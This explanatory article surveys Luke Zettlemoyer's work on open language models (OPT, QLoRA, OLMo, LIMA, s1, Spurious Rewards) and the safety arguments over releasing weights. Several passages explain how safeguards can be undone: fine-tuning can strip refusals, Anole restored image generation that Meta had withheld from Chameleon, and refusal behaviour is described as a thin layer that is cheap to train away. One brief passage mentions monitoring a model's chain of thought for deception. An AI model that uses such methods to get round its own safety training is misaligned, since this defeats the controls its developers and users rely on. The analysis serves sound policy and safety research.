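# Luke Zettlemoyer on open language models and their research and safety trade-offs

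## Who Luke Zettlemoyer is and what he has said about openness

Luke Zettlemoyer is a professor at the University of Washington and a senior research director at Meta. He works on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, and has co-written many of the papers behind open language models, which are text-producing programs whose weights (the numbers inside the model) anyone can download. AI researchers and policymakers have argued for years over whether companies should release such models, since a release helps outside researchers and customers but cannot be undone. Zettlemoyer has said little about that argument directly, so most of the evidence for his views comes from his research and from what his teams chose to publish.

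Zettlemoyer studied at North Carolina State University and took his doctorate at MIT in 2009, with a thesis on mapping sentences to logical form, a formal expression that a computer can run as a query or a command. After postdoctoral work in Edinburgh, he joined the University of Washington in 2010, according to its computer science department, the Allen School (2022). He was also a senior research manager at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, until Facebook hired him in March 2018, as Cosmic Log's *Facebook escalates AI talent wars* (2018) reported. The biography in Nanyang Technological University's *Mixed-modal Language Modeling by Professor Luke Zettlemoyer* (2026) gives both of his current posts, as does his own University of Washington page. In 2024, members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, elected him vice-president-elect,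 as Zhao (2024) announced in *ACL 2024 Election Results*, though his biographies say he was elected president. The ACL committee list for 2026 has him as vice president, and under ACL rules the vice president becomes president a year later, so his presidency falls in 2027 and no presidential address is due from him yet.

### How a language model gets trained

The abstract of his 2025 keynote, in ACL's *Keynotes*, lists the usual stages as tokenization, pretraining, sometimes "mid-training", and post-training. Tokenization cuts text into units called tokens, usually words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)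 over all positions t in the data. Slides from a 2025 course at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) describe another common task, masked language modelling, in which the developer hides some tokens and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. A pretrained model needs less data to learn a new task than one trained from scratch, and one expensive model can be used for many tasks.

*Rethinking Pretraining*, Zettlemoyer's slides for a spring 2026 course, gives 15 trillion as the figure for a modern model's training data, while some of the post-training recipes it describes use a thousand examples. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers do this by showing it good answers or rewarding the answers they prefer. Fine-tuning is the general name for further training of an existing model on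 a smaller, chosen dataset. The original developer can fine-tune a model, and so can anyone else who has the weights, whether to make it better at reading medical notes or to remove its refusals. Zettlemoyer holds that nearly all of a model's abilities come from pretraining. If he is right, anyone who has the weights also has those abilities, however post-training has changed the model's behavior.

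### Degrees of openness

| Degree | What outsiders get | What they can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Answers from a model on the company's servers | Query the model and judge it by its answers | Watch for misuse, change the model, cut off a user |
| Open weights | The trained parameters | Run the model privately, inspect it, fine-tune it | Set licence terms, without any technical hold over the copies |
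| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) | Also retrain the model, and trace a behaviour to the data or to a point in training | Set licence terms, without any technical hold over the copies |

People often use "open" for both of the lower rows, and in August 2025 that caused a public disagreement. OpenAI, which until then had only sold access to its leading models, published the weights of its gpt-oss models. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, as The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, notes. OpenAI described the architecture in some detail, including the number of layers and the total and active parameters, but disclosed only that the training data had a "focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". GeekWire reported the response of Hanna Hajishirzi, a senior director at Ai2, a professor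 at the University of Washington and a co-author of several of Zettlemoyer's papers. She welcomed the release but said it fell short of what Ai2 considers meaningful openness, which includes open data, transparent training methods, intermediate checkpoints and shared evaluations.

Hajishirzi proposed a standard that her own institute's OLMo models already met, so she had something to gain from it. But her complaint has substance, because without the data an outsider cannot check whether a model was trained on the test questions, or which texts gave it a bias. MIT CSAIL's *The OLMo Cookbook*, a notice for a talk by an Ai2 speaker, states that many open models come without training data or recipes, which hampers research on how data shapes a model's abilities and risks.

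OpenAI had offered a different kind of transparency. It said it had not directly supervised the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, so that researchers could monitor it for signs of misuse or deception. It also put up $500,000 for a challenge to find new safety problems. Outsiders can do real safety work with these, but they get little help in tracing a behaviour back to its source in the training data.

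### The research that made his name

Zettlemoyer's reputation in pretraining rests on models that came out before most of this vocabulary settled. ELMo (2018), from Ai2 and the University of Washington, gave each word a list of numbers that depended on its sentence, so "bank" beside a river and "bank" beside a loan got different numbers. RoBERTa (2019) showed that Google had undertrained its masked model BERT, because more text, longer training and larger batches raised the scores with almost no change to the design. BART (2019) learned to restore passages that had been damaged, for example by deleting spans or shuffling sentences, which made it good at writing tasks such as summarising. XLM-R (2019) applied masked training to text in 100 languages at once and made some of its largest gains in languages with little text. The teams published weights and code for all four, as was ordinary academic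 practice at the time, so the models are at least open-weight.

The more recent Byte Latent Transformer, which Artidoro Pagnoni and colleagues published in December 2024, has no tokenizer. It won an outstanding paper award at the ACL's 2025 meeting (Allen School, 2025). Developers fix a tokenizer's vocabulary before pretraining and can hardly change it afterwards. Tokenizers also break text in less prominent languages into something close to single bytes (the smallest units in which computers store text), so speakers of those languages get worse answers and pay more for them. A model that reads raw bytes avoids this, but Zettlemoyer estimates that a plain one costs roughly twenty times as much to train.

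The Byte Latent Transformer cuts that cost by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. A small model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, using the entropy H = −Σ p(b) log p(b), summed over every possible byte b. A new patch begins when H rises above a set threshold, so a patch usually holds one byte that is hard to predict and the easier ones that follow. A small encoder compresses each patch, a large transformer (the standard neural network for language) runs once per patch instead of once per byte, and a small decoder turns its output back into bytes. With patches of four bytes on average, the model improved with added computing power at the same rate as token-based models. With patches of eight, it roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 while running twice as fast. The comparisons stop at 8 billion parameters and about a trillion tokens, so they don't show how the design behaves at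 the size of the largest current models. Meta has published the code and the models.

### His statements, in order

Zettlemoyer's earliest public discussion of openness under his own name is a podcast interview of 9 October 2023. The episode notes for TWIML's *Scaling Multi-Modal Generative AI with Luke Zettlemoyer* (2023) list "the significance of open source and open science" among the subjects, along with image generation and the effect of data on models. The notes list only topics and papers, so they don't show what position he took on openness.

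The project description for his 2025 fellowship from AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, is more definite. According to the description, in Schmidt Sciences' *Luke Zettlemoyer*, developers of frontier models assume that the best results on any task will come from one huge model, which "a centralized authority" builds from all the data it can get. The description disputes this and proposes breaking up the single model to improve performance, "open up the development process" and make data use more responsible. It switches between "Zettlemoyer's project" and "we", so the wording may be partly the funder's. It is also a pitch for research money, and Schmidt Sciences files the project under "Capabilities".

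In the AI2050 project description, "open" refers to who takes part in building a model. The description includes no promise that anyone may download the result, so it is not an endorsement of open weights. Shared development and public release can happen separately. A hospital might contribute to a shared model precisely because it never has to publish its records, and a company might train a model entirely in-house and then post the weights.

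He developed the same idea in technical terms in his keynote at the ACL's 2025 meeting. The abstract describes "decentralized, modular training algorithms" that isolate the influence of particular data on particular parts of a model. It also describes effective alignment (the part of post-training that shapes how a model behaves) as "still essential for controlling model behavior". MLSys, a machine-learning systems conference, reused the abstract almost word for word in *Rethinking Pretraining*, its notice for a 2026 talk.

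In October 2025 he gave a keynote at COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling, about models that produce text and images in any order. The abstract, in COLM's *Keynotes and Panel*, compares two designs from his group, Chameleon and Transfusion. He argued against turning everything into tokens and for hybrids that combine next-token prediction with diffusion, a method that builds an image by removing noise step by step. *COLM 2025 Highlights & Research Direction*, by the company laboratory Megagon Labs, summarises the talk the same way. Neither text discusses releases or safety, which were covered in other sessions. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic gave a keynote on whether the harms of language models are worth it, and Azalia Mirhoseini, Junyang Lin and Eric Wallace spoke on a separate panel about open models.

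Two later texts also discuss decentralization. In *Rethinking Data Use in Large Language Models*, Min, Hajishirzi and Zettlemoyer (2025) list it among the aims for the next generation of models and suggest separating freely licensed text from copyrighted text so that a model can use them differently. The article shares its title with Sewon Min's 2024 doctoral thesis, which Zettlemoyer co-supervised, so the argument probably originated with her.

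The spring 2026 lecture slides are closer to his own voice, although the title slide credits projects led by seventeen colleagues. One slide, headed "A Decentralized Future", pictures many parties sharing computation, developing parts of a model at different times and shaping which data it covers. Another lists faults of ordinary training, in which every example updates every parameter. One of these faults bears on safety, namely that such training "increases risk" because developers cannot remove unwanted kinds of data once the model is in use. The plainest remark on openness comes near the end, where he invites students to do research on two of his group's systems: "Code and models are open, anyone can study these right now!" This is a scientist's reason for releasing models, and he does not weigh it against any drawbacks.

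### Open letters and his employer's stake

A signature would be more direct evidence of Zettlemoyer's views, but the letters on open models don't provide one. By early August, more than 270 organisations, including Meta, had signed the July 2026 letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but the list includes no individuals. The ATOM Project, which began in August 2025, does collect personal signatures. The fifteen "notable signatories" on its front page include two of Zettlemoyer's co-authors, Percy Liang of Stanford and Ali Farhadi of Ai2, but not Zettlemoyer himself. His absence isn't evidence of his opinion, because the front page shows only prominent names from a longer list and people have many reasons for not signing letters.

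Supporters of open models disagree about how to build strong ones, a question close to Zettlemoyer's work. The ATOM campaign wants a few American centres with more than 10,000 leading chips each, and warns that spreading the money over many small projects will not produce leading models. In 2025 it said such models need 100 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Zettlemoyer's project is a bet that many separate efforts can add up to one strong model. The largest modular system in his 2026 slides has 37 billion parameters, and the slides describe the next step in scale as the way to "see where things break". On present evidence, ATOM has the better case about what it takes to build a leading model now, and Zettlemoyer's approach remains untested at the sizes ATOM describes.

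Meta's position is not a reliable guide to Zettlemoyer's. The company championed open weights from the first Llama release in 2023, but by the summer of 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was signalling that future models might stay closed, citing safety concerns, as GeekWire noted. A year later Meta signed a letter that calls open weights important to American leadership but concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Zettlemoyer kept his post and his research theme throughout. His case against a "centralized authority" is also in tension with Meta's practice of training very large models in-house, so it is hard to dismiss as a company line. But a senior employee may feel less free to criticise a release, or a decision against one, than a professor with no such tie. His statements are therefore decent evidence of what he wants to build and why he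 thinks researchers need access to models, but weak evidence of how much risk he would accept in exchange, which none of them addresses.

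## What his teams released and what was held back

Zettlemoyer's collaborators or their employers made quite different decisions about who would get each finished model and in what form. They usually gave reasons, so the releases fill in some of what his own statements leave out.

### OPT, 2022

In early 2022 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, but did not release the weights. Meta trained a family of models to match it, the largest of which was the same size. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), which lists Zettlemoyer as its last author, describes the work. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. People had to apply for the largest, and Meta limited access to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. The licence prohibited commercial use.

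Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) states that the licence was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The announcement, published seventeen months before the podcast interview, names Susan Zhang, Mona Diab and Zettlemoyer as its writers, but it is a company text and there is no way to tell which parts are his. It argues for access on the grounds that researchers who cannot get at a model cannot design ways to detect or reduce its harms, which leaves that work to whoever can afford to train one. The paper goes further and calls for the research community as a whole to define risk, harm and bias, which it describes as "only possible when models are available for study".

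Meta also published the team's logbook, a day-by-day record of the training run. Training the largest model took 992 graphics processors (GPUs). Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. When the training error rose sharply, the team lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Papers usually omit these details, though they affect the headline figures. Zhang and colleagues claim a carbon footprint of 75 tonnes, a seventh of the estimated 500 for GPT-3, but they add that including trial runs, the smaller models and downtime would roughly double their figure.

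In safety tests, the team had OPT-175B continue each of 10,000 prompts from a standard collection 25 times and scored how toxic the continuations were. They were more toxic than those of both GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether a model prefers sentences that express a stereotype, OPT-175B scored 69.5 against GPT-3's 67.2, where lower is better. The two models scored about the same on a second stereotype test. When neither model had seen examples, OPT-175B was better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements, with an F1 score (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms) of 0.667 against 0.628.

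Zhang and colleagues suspected that OPT's toxicity and its skill at detecting toxicity had the same cause, a large amount of unmoderated Reddit discussion in the training data. They also suspected that the hate-speech comparison was unfair, because OpenAI might have put safety controls between GPT-3 and its customers. This is a small illustration of their case for access, since someone with OPT's weights knows exactly which model is answering, unlike GPT-3's customers at the time.

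Zettlemoyer and his co-authors concluded that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment". They had not applied any of the known methods for reducing toxicity to OPT because they aimed to replicate GPT-3. Releasing such a model makes sense for research, but the restrictions fit that purpose less well. Meta vetted applicants only for the 175-billion-parameter model, while the 66-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data, was available without an application.

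### QLoRA, 2023

Weights are of limited use to people who can't run or change them. Meta AI reported that running OPT-175B took 16 high-end GPUs, and fine-tuning a model takes far more memory than running it. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) at the University of Washington reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning enough to fit a 65-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Zettlemoyer is again the last author.

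Ordinary fine-tuning of a model that size needs more than 780 GB of memory, or 12 bytes per parameter. That matches the usual bookkeeping: two bytes for the parameter, two for its gradient (which way to adjust it, and how strongly), and eight for two running averages that the training algorithm keeps. QLoRA freezes the original parameters, so the last ten bytes disappear. Beside each frozen matrix W it adds two thin matrices, L₁ and L₂, called adapters, and trains only those. For an input X the layer computes

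Y = XW + s·XL₁L₂

where s is a fixed scaling number. Take a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, and adapters with an inner width of 64, the width Dettmers and colleagues used. W holds about 67 million numbers and the adapters hold about one million.

QLoRA also saves memory by storing W in 4 bits per parameter. It divides each block of 64 weights by the largest absolute value in the block, then rounds each result to the nearest of 16 fixed levels between −1 and 1. Trained weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so the levels are closer together there and each is used about equally often. QLoRA must also store each block's divisor. At 32 bits each, the divisors would add half a bit per parameter, so QLoRA compresses them to 0.127 bits per parameter. When a layer runs, the software converts its weights back to 16 bits for the calculation.

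| Memory for a 65-billion-parameter model | Ordinary fine-tuning | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Original parameters | 65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 GB | 65 billion × ½ byte = 32.5 GB |
| Scaling constants | none | about 1 GB |
| Gradients and running averages for the original parameters | 65 billion × 10 bytes = 650 GB | none |
| Sum | 780 GB | about 33.5 GB |

On a 48 GB card that leaves roughly 14 GB for the adapters, their own gradients and the intermediate results.

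With this method the team turned Meta's LLaMA into a chatbot, Guanaco, using 9,209 example conversations and 24 hours on a single GPU. Judged by GPT-4, Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's level on one benchmark. Dettmers and colleagues warn against trusting such benchmarks, and GPT-4's judgments of individual answers agreed only weakly with people's. The team's central claim, made in the abstract, is that the method preserves the quality of full fine-tuning, but they concede in the limitations section that they never established this at 33 or 65 billion parameters because the comparison would have required too many resources. Their results do show that one person with one GPU can substantially change how a large model behaves.

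QLoRA's impact statement acknowledges that easier fine-tuning could both help and harm safety. It calls fine-tuning "a dual-use technology that can be abused to cause harm", but the team still expects a broadly positive effect. They argue that wide access allows more independent analysis than leaving the technology with large corporations that release neither models nor code for auditing. It could also protect privacy, they argue, because people could tune a model on their own data without sending it anywhere. The statement has two sentences on misuse and doesn't estimate how much there would be. The team's safety testing of Guanaco consisted mostly of one bias benchmark, on which it scored much better than the LLaMA model it came from.

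QLoRA also changed the consequences of Meta's earlier decision to release LLaMA's weights. At the time of the release, fine-tuning the largest version took a rack of expensive hardware. A few months later, QLoRA made it possible on a single GPU, and Meta could not undo the release. Any developer who releases weights takes a similar risk, because later techniques may change what people can do with them.

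### OLMo and Dolma, 2024

Ai2's OLMo is the fullest release Zettlemoyer co-authored. With *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) published models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the training and evaluation code, the measurements logged during training, and more than 500 intermediate checkpoints. The code and weights have a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released the training data separately in *Dolma*, a collection of three trillion tokens reduced from about 200 terabytes of raw text. OPT's release was more complete in one respect, because Meta's logbook recorded the runs that diverged or failed, which the OLMo paper leaves out.

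Researchers can use the training data for studies that the weights alone don't allow. Soldaini and colleagues list studies of memorisation (whether a model can recite its training text), of test questions that leaked into the training set, and of which documents led to a given behaviour. OLMo's files let an outsider reconstruct the exact contents and order of every training batch. Since the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about four billion tokens, a researcher can compare the model shortly before and after it was trained on a particular document.

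Open data also makes clean tests possible. Before training, Groeneveld and colleagues removed every document that shared a paragraph with the benchmark they planned to use to measure how well the model predicts text. Meta reported that Llama 2's training data contained questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, but outsiders had to rely on that report because they could not search the data.

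The plan to publish the dataset affected what went into it. Soldaini and colleagues left out Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that LLaMA's developers had used and that was already the subject of lawsuits. They also filtered out personal information, a step earlier recipes had barely covered, because anyone would be able to read the text. Public scrutiny probably led to more careful selection, but it also made the collection smaller than a private one could be. The later FlexOlmo project is an attempt to avoid this limit by letting owners contribute to a model without publishing their text. Groeneveld and colleagues expect that toxic, personal and copyrighted material remains despite the filtering, and copies of a dataset are as hard to recall as copies of a model.

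OLMo's safety figures can be used to argue for or against open release. On a test that prompts for hateful text, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model gave toxic output 81.4% of the time. The rate fell to 14.4% after training on example conversations and to 1.7% after training on preferred answers. Ai2 published the model at all three stages, along with the data for each, so anyone can study what lowered the rate or download the more toxic pretrained version.

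The ethics statement in the OLMo paper is the most explicit judgement on the trade-off in any of these releases. It acknowledges that people may use the models in harmful ways, but argues that openness will also speed up work on preventing those harms. It adds that a stricter licence would not have removed the overall risk, because comparable models were already available under permissive licences. It concludes that "this trade-off on the side of being more open is the best option". Zettlemoyer co-signed this position only as one of the paper's 43 authors.

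The argument that comparable models were already available is reasonable for OLMo, which performed about as well as Llama 2 and other existing models. It is weaker as a general rule. A release that only matches existing models adds little risk, but it gives people another model with that ability, and the next developer can cite it to justify a further release. The argument also doesn't support releasing a model stronger than any already available.

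### Chameleon and the argument over weights

Chameleon, the group's 2024 model, handles images and text as a single stream of tokens. Meta published weights for two sizes that June under a research licence, but it withheld image generation, so the released versions took in images and text and produced only text. Meta acknowledged that risks remained after its safety work but did not specify them. The following month, outside researchers published Anole, a version of Chameleon that they had fine-tuned to produce images again.

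Withholding one ability from otherwise public weights is evidently fragile, and people who oppose releasing the weights of powerful models start their argument there. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. A company that only sells access can still step in when its model turns out to help criminals. Further training can also remove an open model's safeguards, so the developer has to judge every model that someone could make from the released one. The tools for making those models may also get much cheaper, as they did with QLoRA. Only a few capable and ill-intentioned users are needed to do serious damage.

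The OPT, QLoRA and OLMo papers reply that developers miss faults, or have reasons to keep quiet about them, and that outsiders need real access to find them. Some evidence supports this. Outsiders need the weights, and in some cases the data, to properly investigate the doubts about GPT-3's hidden controls, the leaked test questions and the effect of each training stage on toxicity.

But a developer can give outsiders access to a model without giving it to everyone, as Meta did when it shared OPT-175B's weights with vetted researchers and kept some say over who held them. The drawback is that the developer picks its own examiners and may turn away difficult ones, so much depends on how far one trusts the developer, or some independent body, to choose fairly. Much also depends on what happens once somebody finds a fault. A company can fix a model on its own servers for every user, but a fix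 to open weights reaches only the next release and the people who update, and anyone who wants the faulty version can keep it. That drawback seems tolerable, given what researchers learned, for models like OPT and OLMo, whose main problem was toxic text, but it is much harder to accept for a model that can break into computers.

What happens after a model is released can't settle whether the release did net harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had held it back. Someone who misuses an OLMo model might have done the same with Llama 2, and a researcher who finds a flaw in OPT might have found it with vetted access. Misuse is also harder to see than research, because researchers name the model they used in their papers, while people who write scams or malware have strong reasons not to. The known good uses would therefore probably far outnumber the known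 bad ones whether or not the release did net harm.

### Meta and Moonshot in 2026

In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. On 10 August it released an open-weight model and promised more, while Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The August model, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion parameters and can run on a PC with one consumer GPU. Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model* that its licence is as permissive as OLMo's. These were company decisions and are not evidence of what Zettlemoyer thinks.

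In October Meta published a version of Muse Spark itself, with 816 billion parameters. Meta advertises in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model runs on two desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. At 16 bits per parameter the weights alone would take 1,632 GB, so that copy must use the kind of compression QLoRA relies on. The licence sets some commercial terms but lets many developers use the model for free. Meta says that it gave the model additional safety post-training because open weights carry their own considerations, and that the model met the thresholds in the company's risk framework. But post-training is the layer that later users can most easily undo, so good results for the model as shipped are only part of what one would want to know before releasing it.

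The Chinese company Moonshot intervened earlier in the process. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training, so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin gives the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

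| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its open-weight predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. This drop in ability is real but small compared with the jump from K3, and Moonshot deserves credit for measuring and publishing it. Removing the attack material evidently left most of the skill in place, perhaps because finding and exploiting a flaw takes much the same knowledge as ordinary programming, at which K3.1 Pro is very good.

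The launch post on Kimi's site describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more post-training, so the rise from 33.3% to 81% needed no new pretraining. If Zettlemoyer is right that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities, much of the ability behind the higher score was already in the K3 weights, which Moonshot had published earlier. Otherwise, the model learned it in post-training. Either way, K3's score was a poor guide to how capable someone with enough computing power could make the model by training its weights further.

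Moonshot's reason for the cuts is a version of the OLMo paper's point about comparable models, and the scores partly support it. The released model solved fewer tasks than DeepSeek's, which people could already download, but more than twice as many as Moonshot's earlier open model.

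## Training experiments on alignment and on separating data

Moonshot's scores don't show how much a model learns after pretraining. In the spring 2026 lecture, Zettlemoyer said, "Almost everything comes from pretraining." He doubts that a model can learn much more from post-training, because it adds far less than a trillion tokens to the 15 trillion of pretraining.

He added two caveats. He asked whether developers can skip careful post-training and answered "Absolutely not!", because post-training exposes a model's abilities and gives developers better control over them. He also wrote that the "jury is still out" on whether very large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, suggest the opposite.

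Token counts can't answer this question, because a model trained with an automatic checker can write and test as many solutions as its developer will pay for, and some of them may be better than anything in the pretraining text. Three experiments from papers that Zettlemoyer co-wrote provide better evidence.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection. They varied the prompts but kept the answers in one helpful style.

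The team then showed crowd workers 300 new prompts, each with an answer from LIMA and one from another model. The workers judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also beat a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their best evidence is a small follow-up experiment in which they added 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's training set, which had none. The share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model how to converse, so the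 model must already have had most of that ability.

The main comparison is less convincing, because crowd workers comparing advice and recipes partly judge style, which the hypothesis expects a thousand examples to teach. Zhou and colleagues also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and they concede that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product. Zettlemoyer estimates in the lecture that the thousand examples get about 80% of the way to a much more complex alignment scheme.

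His group has also reduced the human work that alignment training requires. In instruction backtranslation (2023), a model writes instructions that existing web texts would answer, then picks the best pairs of instruction and text to train on. ALMA (2024) starts with a small set of examples and has a model generate about a million more.

Reasoning is a harder test of the claim than chat. Zettlemoyer and Weijia Shi proposed using only 1,000 examples for *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), according to the paper's contributions note. The team collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted, then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

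They also found a way to make the model think for longer. When it is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model carries on from there. In one example the model counted two r's in "raspberry", and after "Wait" it recounted and found three. The results on AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 problems, were:

| Version | Score | Problems solved |
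|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before the fine-tuning | 26.7% | 8 |
| After 1,000 examples picked at random from the pool | 36.7% | 11 |
| After the 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 15 |
| The same, with "Wait" | 56.7% | 17 |

So adding "Wait" let the model solve two more problems, and the gain levelled off after about six uses. Wu (2025) replies in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that most of the apparent link between longer thinking and higher scores comes from the other half of the method, which lowers the model's score by cutting its reasoning short. Models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learn to reason for longer through reinforcement learning, exceed their earlier peak scores.

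Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model could already reason and that fine-tuning activated this ability. Their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 training answers correct, which supports their view, since the model was probably learning a way of working more than new mathematics. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through Alibaba's post-training, and the examples came from a Gemini model built for reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that one model can pick up another's way of reasoning from only 1,000 examples, but it shows much less about where that reasoning first came from. A model of the same size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800 times as many examples scored 72.6%, so more post-training did help.

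### Random rewards

The strangest result comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They used a common kind of reinforcement learning for mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

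so answers that beat the average become more likely and the rest less likely. Shao and colleagues replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which it had started at 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
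| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Meta's Llama 3 and Ai2's OLMo 2 showed no such gains. Their scores mostly stayed flat or fell with wrong or random rewards, and OLMo improved substantially only with true rewards. Even Qwen gained little from the substitute rewards on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. Its score changes there ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

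Shao and colleagues traced part of Qwen's improvement to writing out its reasoning as Python code, which it could not run. Before the training, 65% of its answers contained such code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the bad rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code.

In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habits. On average, random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down. But the training algorithm ignores further pushes once the probability has moved too far from its starting value, and a common limit is 20% either way. For a token that starts at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08. No probability can reach that, so upward pushes always count, but downward pushes stop counting at 0.72. Tokens that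 are already likely therefore tend to become likelier, which reinforces the model's habits.

Other researchers doubted that the gains were real. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6%. Llama's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on a benchmark published after its release, so it had almost certainly seen the MATH-500 problems in pretraining.

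The starting score is also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several such papers with official or standardised evaluations, and Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a review on a company blog, gives 64.3% as the better baseline. From that baseline, the same final scores would be gains of about 14 points for true rewards and 6.5 for random ones. Shao's team also found, in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that a meaningless prompt raised the model's score by 19.4% without any training. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from getting Qwen to answer in a format that suited it.

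Memorised answers may explain only part of the gains from bad rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers in Qwen where these rewards seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that such rewards can also help where the test data hasn't leaked. Shao and colleagues now write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

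*Spurious Rewards* is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can bring out what a model learned in pretraining, but weak evidence that it can do nothing more. Wu and colleagues tested whether it can do more by generating new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. Correct rewards improved it steadily, past what the team took to be its ceiling before reinforcement learning. The result comes from one small model doing arithmetic, but it is the kind of evidence that counts against Zettlemoyer's claim. Shao and colleagues had limited their own version of the claim to the amounts of computing used in open post-training projects. "Almost everything" therefore looks too strong for models that have been through very large reinforcement learning runs. The experiments better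 support the narrower claim that pretraining largely determines what a little post-training can achieve.

### What a thin layer would mean for open weights

Even the narrower claim matters for releases, because if refusing is mostly a style of answering, someone with the weights can probably train it away with about as little effort as the developer needed to train it in. LIMA's training set had 13 full or partial refusals, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

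As with Moonshot's K3, the Qwen model's score on release was a poor guide to what outsiders could get from it. About seven GPU-hours of extra training raised the number of AIME problems it solved from 8 to 15 out of 30. A developer worried about a dangerous ability should try this kind of low-compute training before publishing the weights, and use the stronger result to decide whether to publish.

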